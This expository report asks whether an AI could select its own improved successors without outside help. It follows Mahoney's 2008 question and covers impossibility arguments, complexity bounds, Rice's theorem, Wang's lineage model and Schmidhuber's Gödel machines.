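# Can an AI choose its own improved successors? Non-evolutionary models of recursive self-improvement

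## What it means for an AI to choose its own successors

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system produces a better system, which then does the same, over many generations. The idea is older than the phrase. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) opens with this passage and collects more than two dozen definitions of this and related ideas. Accounts in this tradition focus on how better systems are built, and they reason that a machine that is good at design will design a better designer. But when a system (the parent) makes a modified version of itself (the child), somebody or something also has to judge whether the child is better, and which of several children is best. The child that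 continues is the successor, and it becomes the next parent.

On 15 June 2008, Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, posted *Is there a model for RSI?* to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and its consequences. Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone knew of a model of recursive self-improvement, by which he meant a simulated environment whose agents improve themselves in intelligence or some other suitable measure. He excluded genetic algorithms because their agents don't judge their own improvement. They make random changes to themselves or to copies, and an external fitness function, "not of the agent's choosing", does the selecting. He also excluded simulations in which agents receive outside information on how to improve, because he required them to figure it out for themselves.

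Mahoney raised the question because he doubted forecasts of a technological singularity, which held that humans would soon build machines smarter than themselves. If so, he reasoned, a programmer should be able to write a simple environment in which agents far below human intelligence improve up to the limits of the computer, with no external intelligence test. He knew of no such program and listed reasons to think it impossible, including that an agent able to test a more intelligent agent reliably would already be that intelligent. The lack of a toy model is weak evidence by itself, since perhaps few people had tried to build one. Still, it is fair to ask for one, because doing so turns a prediction about the future into a program someone can try to write.

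Stuart Armstrong, another member of the list, objected that the phrase "for themselves" had no clear definition. Mahoney answered on 20 June that the parent has "sole authority to make fitness decisions for its children". He conceded that this might be unachievable in practice, because events beyond the parent's control may kill a child, but he thought there should at least be a mathematical model. The parent also needs to be able to evaluate its children. One model under discussion had agents that start out artificially crippled and then remove the handicap, and Mahoney would accept it only if the crippled agents could themselves determine whether their offspring were free of it.

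On 16 September he gave a longer account, which Denis (2008) quoted in a reply, *A model of RSI*. He listed five things that he might count as self-improvement: accumulating knowledge on how to accumulate and use knowledge better, books on how to write books, computer-aided software engineering, computer-aided design of faster computers, and genetically engineering humans for larger brains. He excluded machine learning, human education, evolution, the development of language and culture, and economic development. His reason was that recursive self-improvement uses no external information that was not available at the start. The agents making the improvement must know the goal, how to compute it, and how to test themselves or their offspring for progress toward it. In the excluded cases the goals do not match. A teacher's goals differ from a student's, and evolution favours competitive fitness,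 while animals want to eat, have sex and not die.

The list is hard to defend if any outside information disqualifies a process, because most of the first five examples would then belong with the second five. Someone who writes a book on writing books learns from editors, readers and sales. Engineers who use an old computer to design a faster one have to build the new one and time it, which gives them information nobody had at the start. The distinction based on goals holds up better. Chip designers want a faster computer, know what a faster computer is and test for it themselves, whereas no animal aims at the adaptation of its species.

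### Evolution and breeding

Mahoney defined his model largely by contrast with evolution, so evolution needs a definition too. The standard one comes from Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*; Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited summary. It requires that individuals in a population vary, that the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and that fitness is heritable, so that the offspring of individuals who leave many descendants tend to leave many themselves. Where all three conditions hold, the make-up of the population changes over the generations. The conditions don't require genes or living tissue, so programs that copy themselves with changes can meet them too.

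Darwin, in *The Origin of Species*, explained natural selection by comparing it with selection by breeders. A breeder has a standard in mind, inspects the animals and decides which will mate. In nature nobody makes that choice, but the swiftest wolves catch more deer when food is short, and so have the best chance of surviving and leaving cubs. Darwin thought breeders' selection was much weaker, because they can act only on external, visible characters and they select for their own good, while natural selection acts on every internal organ and for the good of the creature itself. He also described an intermediate case, in which people try to keep the best dogs "without any thought of modifying the breed", but modify it anyway.

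A genetic algorithm is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection. A dairy farmer ranks cows by milk yield and breeds from the top share, and many evolutionary programs do the same with candidates ranked by score. The programmer, not the candidates, supplies the standard. Mahoney's first exclusion therefore covers selective breeding as well as natural selection. Neither a cow nor a wolf chooses its successor, so both belong to an evolutionary process in the sense used here: one in which systems vary, pass on their traits, and continue or die out through a selection that the parent does not make. Mahoney asked for a parent that makes this selection itself, like an animal that is its own breeder. Darwin's complaint about breeders would apply to such a parent too, because it can select only for the differences that its test reveals.

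### Four roles

Choosing a successor involves four jobs, which different parties can do: proposing a change, setting the criterion for which version is better, measuring the versions, and deciding which one to keep. For a program that sorts lists, the change might be a new sorting routine, and the criterion might be how quickly the program sorts a million numbers. Measuring then means timing both versions, and deciding means deleting one of them. The selector is the party that applies the criterion and decides which version continues.

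The criterion for a better successor is different from the measurement of whether a candidate meets it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, merges the two by defining an evaluator as any mechanism that maps a candidate to a quality signal, and "better" as whatever some evaluator defines it to be. This is harmless for a sorting program, where running time is almost the criterion itself. But when a parent AI has to judge a more intelligent child, it hides the problem, because anyone can state the criterion "more intelligent" and almost all the difficulty lies in measuring it. The final decision can also differ from the measurement, as when a firm keeps the lower-scoring of two models because it costs less to run.

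The table assigns the roles in four processes that recur in the debate.

| Process | Who or what proposes the change | Who or what sets the criterion | Who or what measures | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Random variation | The programmer, who writes the fitness function | The fitness function, run on each candidate | A fixed rule in the program that keeps high scorers |
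| Parent that plays chess against its child | The parent, which copies itself with random changes | The rules of chess, which both players accept as the test | The game | The players' agreement that the loser dies |
| Machine that changes itself only on proof | The machine's search through possible programs | The designer, who writes the utility function | A proof that the change is an improvement | The machine, which switches once it has the proof |
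| Company that picks its next model | Staff, with the current model writing much of the code | Staff | Benchmarks, human testers and other models | Staff |

In the genetic algorithm, the candidates contribute only their differences. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) grants that such programs improve, but thinks they are unlikely to make the overall algorithm fundamentally more capable. Mahoney himself suggests the chess match. There the parent helps choose its successor because it has agreed to the terms of the match, although people invented the rules of chess long before.

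The proof row describes the Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Of the four, it leaves the decision most fully to the parent, but its criterion comes from outside. The machine in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* maximises the total reward it expects to collect from the present moment to the end of its run, and it receives each reward as a numerical input.

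*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives recent figures for the company row. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and it describes an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed changes for bugs. In one research project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Claude's agents designed every experiment. The current model therefore does much of the proposing and some of the measuring, but people still set the criterion and choose which model to release.

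Mahoney gave two answers, days apart, to the question of how many of the roles the parent must hold. In a September 2008 post to another mailing list, he described a model in which the parent, "not the environment", decides the goal and measures progress toward it. His list of 16 September requires the agents to know the goal but not to have set it. A machine can hardly meet the stricter version, because somebody wrote the first program and, with it, the program's goal. The weaker version is more useful, and this report uses it from here on. In a non-evolutionary model, then, the parent alone decides which child continues and gets no outside help in judging, though it may have inherited its criterion from a designer. Genetic algorithms and today's companies fail this test. The chess match and the proof machine may pass, depending on how much their tests rely on outside help.

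### Three things "the environment selects" can mean

People who doubt that a parent can choose its successors often argue that the environment selects them in the end, where the environment is everything outside the parent that affects which systems survive and multiply, including people, markets and rival systems. This argument can mean three things, depending on the role the environment plays.

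An AI's environment can set the criterion for selecting its successors. Mahoney held that nobody can define useful output above their own level of intelligence, so we depend on outside tests by systems more complex than a single brain. The two he knew of were the economy, which measures intelligence in dollars, and evolution, which measures it in descendants. If each program in a lineage of trading programs runs only as long as it can pay for its servers, the lineage will get better at earning money, whatever the first program was built to pursue.

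The environment can also supply the measurement while the parent keeps its own criterion, as when engineers time a new chip or a Gödel machine receives reward inputs. Some tests depend on other minds. Members of SL4 had proposed winning an election or producing a blockbuster film as signs of above-human intelligence, and Mahoney pointed out that both require the judgement of a large group of people. If a parent ran its children for office, the voters would supply the measurement, but the parent could still keep a child that lost.

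The last possibility is that the environment determines which children survive, which makes Mahoney's concession about children that die by outside events more important than it looks. The effect depends on whether the deaths have a pattern. A fire in a data centre destroys good and bad children alike, so it delays a lineage without favouring any trait. But if customers keep dropping cautious models in favour of bold ones, and boldness passes from parent to child, then Lewontin's three conditions hold and the population grows bolder whatever the individual parents would have preferred. This can happen even if each parent chooses carefully among its own children, because the environment is still selecting among lineages.

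An argument for one of these meanings does not support the others. For example, a company that needs users to try out its model relies on outside measurement, but it may or may not have adopted the users' taste as its own criterion. Markets and wild nature tend to fill all three roles at once, which may be why people so rarely separate the meanings of the phrase.

### How people use the term now

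Since 2008 the term "recursive self-improvement" has spread far beyond the mailing lists and become less precise. According to a July 2026 note by two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, everyone who uses the term means some feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve. Some people apply it to any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that runs without people. The two researchers and their co-authors avoided it as a technical term in their own paper for this reason. Cunningham records that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses the term in two senses: a "maximalist" one, in which a system autonomously designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound.

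In an older usage, recursive self-improvement must accelerate within the system itself. Yampolskiy says a recursively self-improving system must get "better at getting better", and he gives an optimising compiler as an example of a program that does not. The compiler rewrites other programs to run faster, and it can take its own source code as input. The first pass might gain 20% in speed and the second 3%, and after a few more the gain is zero.

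This report uses a plainer sense, close to that of the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, in which a system improves itself and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. The gains have to continue over many generations, so the compiler still does not qualify. The gains don't have to get larger each time, and people may take part.

None of these definitions specifies who picks the successor. A model could design its successor entirely alone, as Anthropic's definition requires, and a committee could still choose which of five such designs to release. The nearest current term to Mahoney's idea is the "closed loop" of Chen and colleagues, in which a system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. They find few examples, because in nearly all the work they surveyed an automatic signal scores the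 changes but people audit the outcomes and control deployment. Their "open-ended" recursive self-improvement requires more than Mahoney did, because the system must also rewrite the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external standard. A parent that always applied the same criterion unaided would meet Mahoney's requirements without being open-ended in their sense.

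## The argument that no parent can produce or recognise a smarter child

Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that the idea of an AI improving itself indefinitely had acquired the label "bootstrap fallacy", and that attempts to build such a system had failed consistently for half a century. Those failures show only that the task is hard, but two items on Mahoney's list of June 2008 would, if true, make it impossible. The first is that an agent able to reliably produce or test a smarter agent would already be that smart. The second is that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity.

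### An agent that could do it would already be that smart

A parent that changes its own code at random may produce a smarter child by luck, but it has no reason to keep that child unless it can distinguish it from the failures. Reliable improvement therefore requires a test, and the obvious one is a set of questions. If the parent can mark the answers only by working them out itself, it can't tell a correct answer that it couldn't have found from a mistake, so a brilliant child gets the same marks as one that only equals the parent. People face the same difficulty. As Mahoney pointed out, we do not know how to test for IQs above 200.

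This is a good argument against tests that the parent can grade only by solving them itself. It is much weaker when an answer is far easier to check than to find, as with the factors of a large number.

Mahoney himself allowed for an iterative process that leads to higher intelligence, which the argument is supposed to rule out. In September 2008 he was discussing a proposal by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter to define intelligence as the reward an agent can expect to accumulate across environments simulated by random programs. Mahoney wrote that we don't know which environments are useful, and that anyone who knew would already have the intelligence in question, or at least "an iterative process" for reaching it. A parent could have such a process without yet having the intelligence.

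The claim that no agent can produce a smarter one is weaker than the claim that no agent can test a smarter one. In the essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky dismisses the first claim as the sophistry that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". A defender can answer that she neither designed nor tested her son. Yudkowsky's other example is harder to answer. A whole future ecology may in some sense be implicit in one self-replicating strand of RNA in a tidal pool, but the ecology can do far more than the strand in the same time.

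### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

In 2015 Yampolskiy tried to turn the claim about producing a smarter agent into a proof. It has four steps:

1. Take a program, R1, that cannot solve some problem X.
2. Suppose that R1 rewrites its own source code and that the rewritten program solves X.
3. R1 made the rewrite, so the rewriting could be part of R1's own procedure for solving X.
4. Then R1 could solve X after all, which contradicts step 1. So R1 cannot make any change that would let it solve X.

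The argument depends on what "cannot solve" means in step 1. Suppose R1 multiplies by repeated addition, on a computer that does a billion additions a second, and X is to multiply two 20-digit numbers within one second. Repeated addition would take thousands of years. R1 spends an hour searching for other methods, finds long multiplication and rewrites itself. The new version needs about 400 single-digit multiplications and finishes almost at once.

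If step 1 means that R1 cannot solve X within a second, there is no contradiction, because R1's search takes an hour. If it means that R1 could never solve X, however long it ran and whatever it rewrote, there is a contradiction, but R1 was never such a program. On that reading the proof is only a tautology. The same reasoning would show that nobody can learn to juggle by practising, since anyone who ends up juggling must have been able to juggle from the start.

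Definitions that mention work and resources avoid this problem. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines "recursive gain" as helping to build a successor that needs less work for its next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement from the same resources and information about the task. If R1's search involves a lot of multiplying, its new version will find the next improvement sooner, which counts as a gain.

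Yampolskiy also gives reasons for doubt that don't depend on the proof. A squirrel cannot understand how its own brain works, and a system that can at first analyse itself completely may lose that ability as it grows more complex. A system that fully simulated itself would use all its memory and have none left to record the result. These obstacles would stop a parent that had to understand or simulate all of itself. But an engineer can speed up one routine in a program without understanding the rest, and can test the new version on a second computer.

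### A theorem about parents that fully understand their children

A more careful argument defines intelligence first. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, argues that under idealised assumptions a lone parent must score higher than any child whose code it knows and whose knowledge it knows to be true. An earlier paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), gives the fully formal version.

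The score uses programs that print only programs of the same kind. A program that stops without printing anything has rank 0, a program that prints only that program has rank 1, and so on. The ranks are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes ω, then ω + 1. A program's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of everything it prints, so a program that prints programs of rank 0, 1, 2 and so on without end has rank ω. An AI's score is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all the programs it knows to be of this kind. Alexander grants that this measures only one aspect of intelligence, mathematical knowledge, but argues that naming ever larger ordinals takes creativity, because any agent can repeat a technique it already has.

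Suppose a parent knows its child's code and knows that the child believes nothing false. From the code, the parent can write a program P that prints every program of this kind the child would ever list. The parent knows that the list contains no errors, so it knows that P is also a program of this kind. P ranks just above everything on the list, so its rank equals the child's score. The parent's score exceeds the rank of every such program it knows, including P, so the parent scores higher than the child.

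A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease for ever. From ω, for example, any step down lands on a counting number, and only finitely many steps remain. A lineage of such parents must therefore end, although the theorem puts no limit on how many generations that takes.

This argument works where Yampolskiy's fails because of how Alexander defines knowledge. An agent "knows" whatever it would list if it had eternity to list it, including everything that follows logically from its other knowledge. The parent therefore already counts as knowing everything it could ever deduce, including what it could deduce from the child's code. The definition doesn't account for how long those deductions take, and Alexander notes that the child might be so much faster that the parent could never feasibly simulate it. A child could therefore know less than its parent by this definition and still be a much better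 engineer.

The theorem also requires the parent to know that its child believes only truths. A parent that keeps a child because it did well on a thousand problems doesn't know this, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. An agent that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, but it can't know that even this copy believes only truths, because it would then know the same of itself, which is impossible for such an agent. Löb's theorem creates a related difficulty for machines that rely on proof.

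In Alexander's way round the result, two parents each write part of the child and keep it secret from the other. If they trust each other, they can both trust the child, though neither knows its full code. This may let a population of AIs keep improving, but it doesn't answer Mahoney's argument, in which one parent has to judge the child alone. It also may not help for long if both parents descend from one ancestor, because an ancestor that could work out the child's code and truthfulness would still outrank the child.

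Yampolskiy recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann expected there to be a critical size for automata that build other automata. Below it, they would produce progressively worse automata, and above it they could produce more complex ones with greater potential. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses much the same question by asking what formal capacity a system needs for its self-improvement to compound rather than degenerate.

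### Whether a machine can output a more complex machine

The algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. If a parent machine outputs a child, a program that generates the parent can be made to generate the child by adding a short instruction to run the parent and return its output. So it seems the child cannot be more complex than the parent.

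On 22 June 2008 Peter de Blanc, another member of the list, showed that this is not quite true. His counterexample survives in a reply that Thomas McCabe posted two days later in the thread Mahoney had started. De Blanc imagined a machine that prints a copy of itself with only the model number changed, increasing it by one each time. The machine and its descendants form an infinite series of distinct machines. Let K be the complexity of the first machine. Only finitely many programs have length K or less, so only finitely many machines have complexity K or less, and some machine in the series must exceed K. The first machine that exceeds K has a parent of complexity K or less, so that parent has output a machine more complex than itself.

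McCabe gave the corrected bound. For a computable function f and an input x, and with K( ) now standing for the complexity of whatever is in the brackets,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(f) + K(x) + c

where c is a small constant. The output can be more complex than the function or the input alone, but it cannot exceed their sum by more than the constant. A parent that works without any input can therefore produce a child more complex than itself by a few bits at most.

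### Mahoney's definitions and the logarithmic bound

Small gains might still add up over many generations, and Mahoney worked out by how much. On 14 September 2008, in a message that Denis later quoted, he announced a "rather trivial" recursively self-improving program and a draft paper that tried to define recursive self-improvement rigorously. Yampolskiy reports the definitions from a version of the paper dated 2010.

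A goal, in these definitions, is a function G that gives every possible output a value. P(t) is the output of program P when it receives the number t as input and can run for t steps, or 0 if it hasn't finished by then. P has the goal G if, from some point on, extra time never lowers the value of its output and enough extra time always raises it. Program Q improves on P if both have the goal G, Q(t) has a higher value than P(t) for some t, and a further condition on longer running times holds. An improving sequence is an endless list of programs, each of which improves on the one before. A program P₁ is recursively self-improving if it begins an improving sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which each program outputs the next when it receives the special input −1.

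These definitions are easy to satisfy. Let G value every number at itself, so that bigger outputs are better. Let program i print i × t when given t, and print its own code with i raised by one when given −1. Each program outdoes its parent once both have time to finish, and the sequence never ends. But this is de Blanc's copying machine with a multiplication added, and nobody would call its descendants more intelligent. On 16 September, in the message that Denis quoted, Mahoney conceded that his definitions did not separate a program that rewrites itself from a simple program with a goal, whose output would be worth more if it had longer to run. The definitions also leave out the parent's judgement, which he had asked for in June. They require each child to be better without requiring any program to test its child or know that it is better.

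The bound on complexity follows from the definition of the sequence. To reproduce generation n, one needs only the first program and the number n: run P₁ on −1, run its output on −1, and repeat until n − 1 runs are complete. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, so

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + smaller terms.

The complexity of generation n can therefore grow no faster than the logarithm of n, or O(log n). Since log₂ of one million is just under 20, generation one million can contain only about 20 bits more than the first program, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. Generation one billion can contain about 30 more. Yampolskiy concludes that even if self-improving programs are possible in theory, they could gain very little knowledge in practice.

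### Information, speed and skill

McCabe replied to this argument before Mahoney published the bound. He wrote that complexity isn't what we care about. A billion personal computers probably have a complexity within a few orders of magnitude of a single one, because "make a billion of these" is a short instruction, but they can do vastly more work. He added that the issue is moot anyway, because any real device takes in very complex input. That second point doesn't apply to Mahoney's parent, which receives no outside information, but the first applies fully.

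Twenty bits are enough to pick out any one of 1,048,576 alternatives. If a parent finds the best design in a list of a million, the result contains at most about 20 bits more than the list and the parent together, even if that design is a thousand times faster than the parent. Similarly, the rules of draughts determine perfect play, so a program that works it out from the rules need be hardly more complex than they are, though researchers needed an enormous amount of computing to do this. The bound limits how much information a lineage can add, but not how much use it can make of the information it has.

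Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* makes the same distinction with a simulated evolution. Suppose a program runs a tournament among 10⁴⁴ artificial organisms and prints the winner. The winner is no more complex than the program that specifies the tournament, however capable the winner has become. Random changes to the winner's code would raise its complexity but probably ruin it. A parent that chooses its changes by coin toss escapes the logarithmic bound, but the extra bits alone don't make its children better. Any improvement has to come from the parent's choice among them.

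Some kinds of improvement do need new information. A program cut off from the outside world cannot work out the population of Lisbon, and neither can its descendants, unless the facts it started with imply the answer. There are also mathematical limits, such as the halting problem: no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Yudkowsky notes that a solver can settle this question for all programs up to a given size only if that size is no greater than the solver's own complexity plus a small constant. *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about prediction. A program that models the world better need not be more complex, but one that can eventually predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity must be highly complex itself.

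A sealed lineage can raise limits of this sort only by its few extra bits. But these are limits on solving every problem up to some size, and Yudkowsky would expect a 500-state Turing machine to get nowhere near solving the halting problem for all machines of up to 500 states. A program that is improving at chess or programming will run out of time or memory long before it reaches these limits.

### Rice's theorem and particular programs

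The complexity argument concerns only what a parent can produce. Rice's theorem (1953) seems to threaten a parent's ability to recognise a better child. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy takes the theorem to mean that nobody can test an arbitrary program for any non-trivial property, such as being very intelligent. He notes that a system searching all possible programs for a better version of itself would need such a test.

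By the theorem, if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, no single algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. Sorting every list correctly is one such property. Given any program A, we can write a program B that first runs A and then sorts the list B was given. B sorts every list correctly if and only if A eventually stops. An algorithm that could always recognise sorting programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

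A parent doesn't need such an algorithm, because it only has to judge the children it makes, and it can make them in a style it knows how to check. Programmers regularly prove that a particular sorting routine works. If the parent can't settle whether a child is better, it can discard that child. It may lose some good children this way, but it doesn't have to accept a bad one. The theorem also doesn't apply to tests with a time limit. To find out whether a child sorts a given thousand lists within ten seconds each, the parent runs it for ten seconds on each list and checks the results. Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem.

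He thinks two other difficulties remain. Most changes are trade-offs, so it may be unclear whether a program better at chess is an improvement on one better at poker. This is a gap in the criterion, and the parent can compare the two programs if its criterion gives each game a weight. But if the criterion is intelligence across all possible environments, the parent also has to test for intelligence above its own level, which Yampolskiy calls an unsolved problem. Mahoney had described this difficulty in 2008, and Rice's theorem adds little to it.

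### A lineage with a perfect score

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) mathematically models how fast a lineage of programs could improve if measuring them required no resources. The model has a finite set of programs, each with a score, where lower is better. The current program generates another program from the set at random. If the new program has a better score, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, the current program generates another. Each program has its own fixed probabilities of generating the others, which don't depend on what happened earlier in the lineage.

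The score measures how good a program is at leading to better ones, as the average number of steps the process needs to get from that program to the best one in the set. In Wang's example with four programs, program 1 is the best. Program 2 generates it with probability 3/4, so program 2 needs 4/3 steps on average. Program 3 generates each of the four with probability 1/4. If program 3 could hand over only to program 1, it would need four steps on average. But it can also hand over to program 2, which is better at finding program 1. Using this improved program to look for the next improvement cuts the average to 8/3.

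Wang then simulated sets of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2²⁰ programs, about a million. The first program in each set generated all the others with equal probability, and each of the rest could generate between 10 and 100 programs, with random weights. The average number of steps from the first program to the best one grew roughly with the logarithm of the set's size, so each doubling added about the same number of steps. Drawing programs blindly from a set of a million would take about a million draws on average to find the best one. In 100 runs on one set of the largest size, the process reached the best program every time.

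The programs in this model are far from "already that smart". They generate their successors at random, and an accurate score identifies the better ones. So the argument that a parent cannot produce a better child would fail if the parent had such a score.

Mahoney's conditions let the agents inherit the goal from a designer but required them to do the computing and testing themselves. Wang's score is a finished table with one measurement for every program, and the calculation behind it starts from the best program, which the lineage is trying to find. A parent that looks up its children in this table has outside help with all of its judging. If the parent computed the table itself, it would meet the conditions but save no work, because, as Wang acknowledges, the calculation takes longer than searching every program for the best one.

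The model therefore shifts the difficulty of improvement from finding better programs to measuring them. Wang leaves open how the process would behave with a score that is biased, noisy or inconsistent, as any practical score might be, and suggests two ways to do without the table. One is to score each program on a design task whose result can be evaluated. The other, more rigorous way is for a program to reason about its own future behaviour, including its later rewrites. Schmidhuber and his colleague Bas Steunebrink had already formulated this as a search for a proof.

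## Choosing a successor by mathematical proof

A parent that can prove its child better doesn't have to try the child out, which matters when there is time for only one trial. Suppose a robot must collect as much reward as it can over a life of 100 years. The only sure way to measure how much a new control program would earn is to run it for the rest of that life, and then no time remains to test another. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed that the robot's program should instead prove how much a new program would earn. Because the program reasons about its own code, he named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

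### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine runs on a computer for a single lifetime of T time steps. Its software, p, has two parts that share the computer's time. A problem solver reads inputs from the environment and acts on them. It can be any existing learning program, even a poor one. A proof searcher looks for a rewrite of p that it can prove worthwhile. The searcher is itself part of p, so a rewrite can replace it too.

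A utility function, u, defines what counts as worthwhile. In Schmidhuber's main example it is the machine's expected future reward, counted from the present step, t:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here s is the machine's state, including its software, and Env is the environment's state. The reward at step t is r(t), and E is the expected value given both states. Designers can choose a different function, such as the worst-case reward, as long as they can define it formally.

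The searcher starts from axioms that the designers write into it. Some describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory and what resources each operation uses. Others record p's initial code, the inputs that count as reward, and the function u. p can contain a description of itself without circularity because a program can print its own code. The axioms also cover whatever the designers know about the environment. The designers may know exactly how it works, or only that it follows one of a large set of probability distributions.

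The searcher looks for proofs by running small proof-writing programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. It divides its time among them according to a prior probability that favours short ones. A technique can add a line to its proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something it has just read from the machine's memory, so it cannot write an invalid line. Reading from memory lets the machine use evidence as well as deduction. For example, if a subroutine has just returned the number 7, a technique can record that fact as a theorem without further argument.

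A technique can also propose a rewrite, in the form of a program called switchprog. Before the machine will run it, a technique has to prove a "target theorem" about some moment t₁ in the near future:

u(switch to switchprog at t₁) > u(leave p as it is at t₁)

The theorem concerns a future moment, t₁, because checking the proof takes time. If enough time remains, the machine waits until t₁ and then hands control to switchprog. This is the only way the machine can rewrite itself, and switchprog may change almost everything, including the searcher.

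The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either. For example, it may be unable to calculate how much reward it will collect in its lifetime, but still be able to prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine will save more time than the change takes to make.

### The optimality theorem

When a machine takes the first improvement it can prove, the proof already accounts for better rewrites it would find by searching longer. Suppose it has found a rewrite, A, that would bring 110 units of reward but delete the proof searcher. Without any rewrite, the problem solver would bring 100. If the machine kept searching, it would soon find another rewrite, B, that would bring 150, less 5 units for the lost time. Leaving p as it is then has a utility of 145, because p includes the searcher that would find B. Since 110 is less than 145, the target theorem for A is false,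 and a machine with true axioms can't prove it.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem applies to any utility function that designers can formalise. If the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. The theorem also extends to later generations, because the child's own rewrites affect how much reward it will collect, and a proof that switching is better has to take them into account.

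This result comes close to restating the condition for a rewrite, so "globally optimal" is a strong name for it. The phrase means that rewriting is better than waiting, for a machine with this searcher, these axioms and this much time. The child may not be the best possible program, and the machine may never find a rewrite it can prove is better.

For "higher utility" to mean more reward in the real world, the theorem also requires axioms that are true, not just consistent. Axioms that lead to no contradiction can still be false. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which a machine gets the most reward by pressing a lever forever, and where it may rightly delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to press faster. If a machine in a different environment had axioms that described the lever environment, it could prove that the same rewrite had higher utility and ruin itself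 by making it.

### What the parent does and what its designers have done

The parent fills every role in choosing its successor except setting the criterion, which its designers did when they wrote u. The parent may replace u, but only after proving that the replacement is better by the old one's standard, so it can't simply adopt a function that would give it enormous rewards. The designers also did part of the measuring in advance, because every proof about a child depends on their axioms.

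Mahoney's conditions allow for this, since they exclude only information that was not available at the start. A parent that needs inputs received while it runs to compare its children has some outside help, but one of Schmidhuber's examples needs almost none. The machine receives a network of points joined by lines of various lengths, and has a fixed time to find a short round trip through all the points. Its only reward comes at the end and equals 1 divided by the length of the best trip it has found. In a task like this, the Gödel machine is a non-evolutionary model of recursive self-improvement, and Schmidhuber published it five years before Mahoney asked for one. However, Mahoney also wanted a program that people could run and watch improve, which the design doesn't provide.

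### How much can such a machine prove?

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine will therefore have to ignore some real improvements because it can't prove they are useful. Schmidhuber replies that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, "humans cannot do much either". This reply is unconvincing, because engineers constantly adopt improvements they have tested but can't prove.

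A better defence is that the target theorem concerns expected utility, so the machine could run trials, record the results as theorems and prove that a rewrite is a good bet. But the proof would have to compare the rewrite with the machine's future without it, including every other rewrite its searcher might still discover, and the value of those undiscovered rewrites is hard to bound. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify by proof than total ones. For example, if it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30, a machine may be able to prove that it should set out now and work out the best route later. A new theory of learning would be much harder to justify by proof.

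The search is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber proves that his searcher takes at most a constant times as long as any given proof technique, but this constant is 1 divided by the technique's prior probability. In a language with 64 instructions, a technique ten instructions long might have a prior probability of about one in 10¹⁸. If the technique needs a thousand steps to write its proof, the searcher may need some 10²¹ steps to find that proof, which would take more than 30,000 years at a billion steps a second. The machine can rewrite its searcher to run faster, but it must first use the slow searcher to find the proof for that rewrite. As a practical measure, Schmidhuber suggests adding useful theorems as axioms at the start, but he leaves open which ones. Yampolskiy judges this kind of search infeasible in practice, and reports the view of the AI researchers Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson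 that only experiments make self-programming tractable.

Designers must also decide how narrowly the axioms should describe the environment. A narrow description may be wrong. Allowing for every environment that a computer could simulate reduces that risk, but makes it harder for the machine to prove that any particular rewrite would help. Even the axioms about hardware are idealised, because real chips make errors. Schmidhuber accepts that a realistic machine would have to attach probabilities to its theorems.

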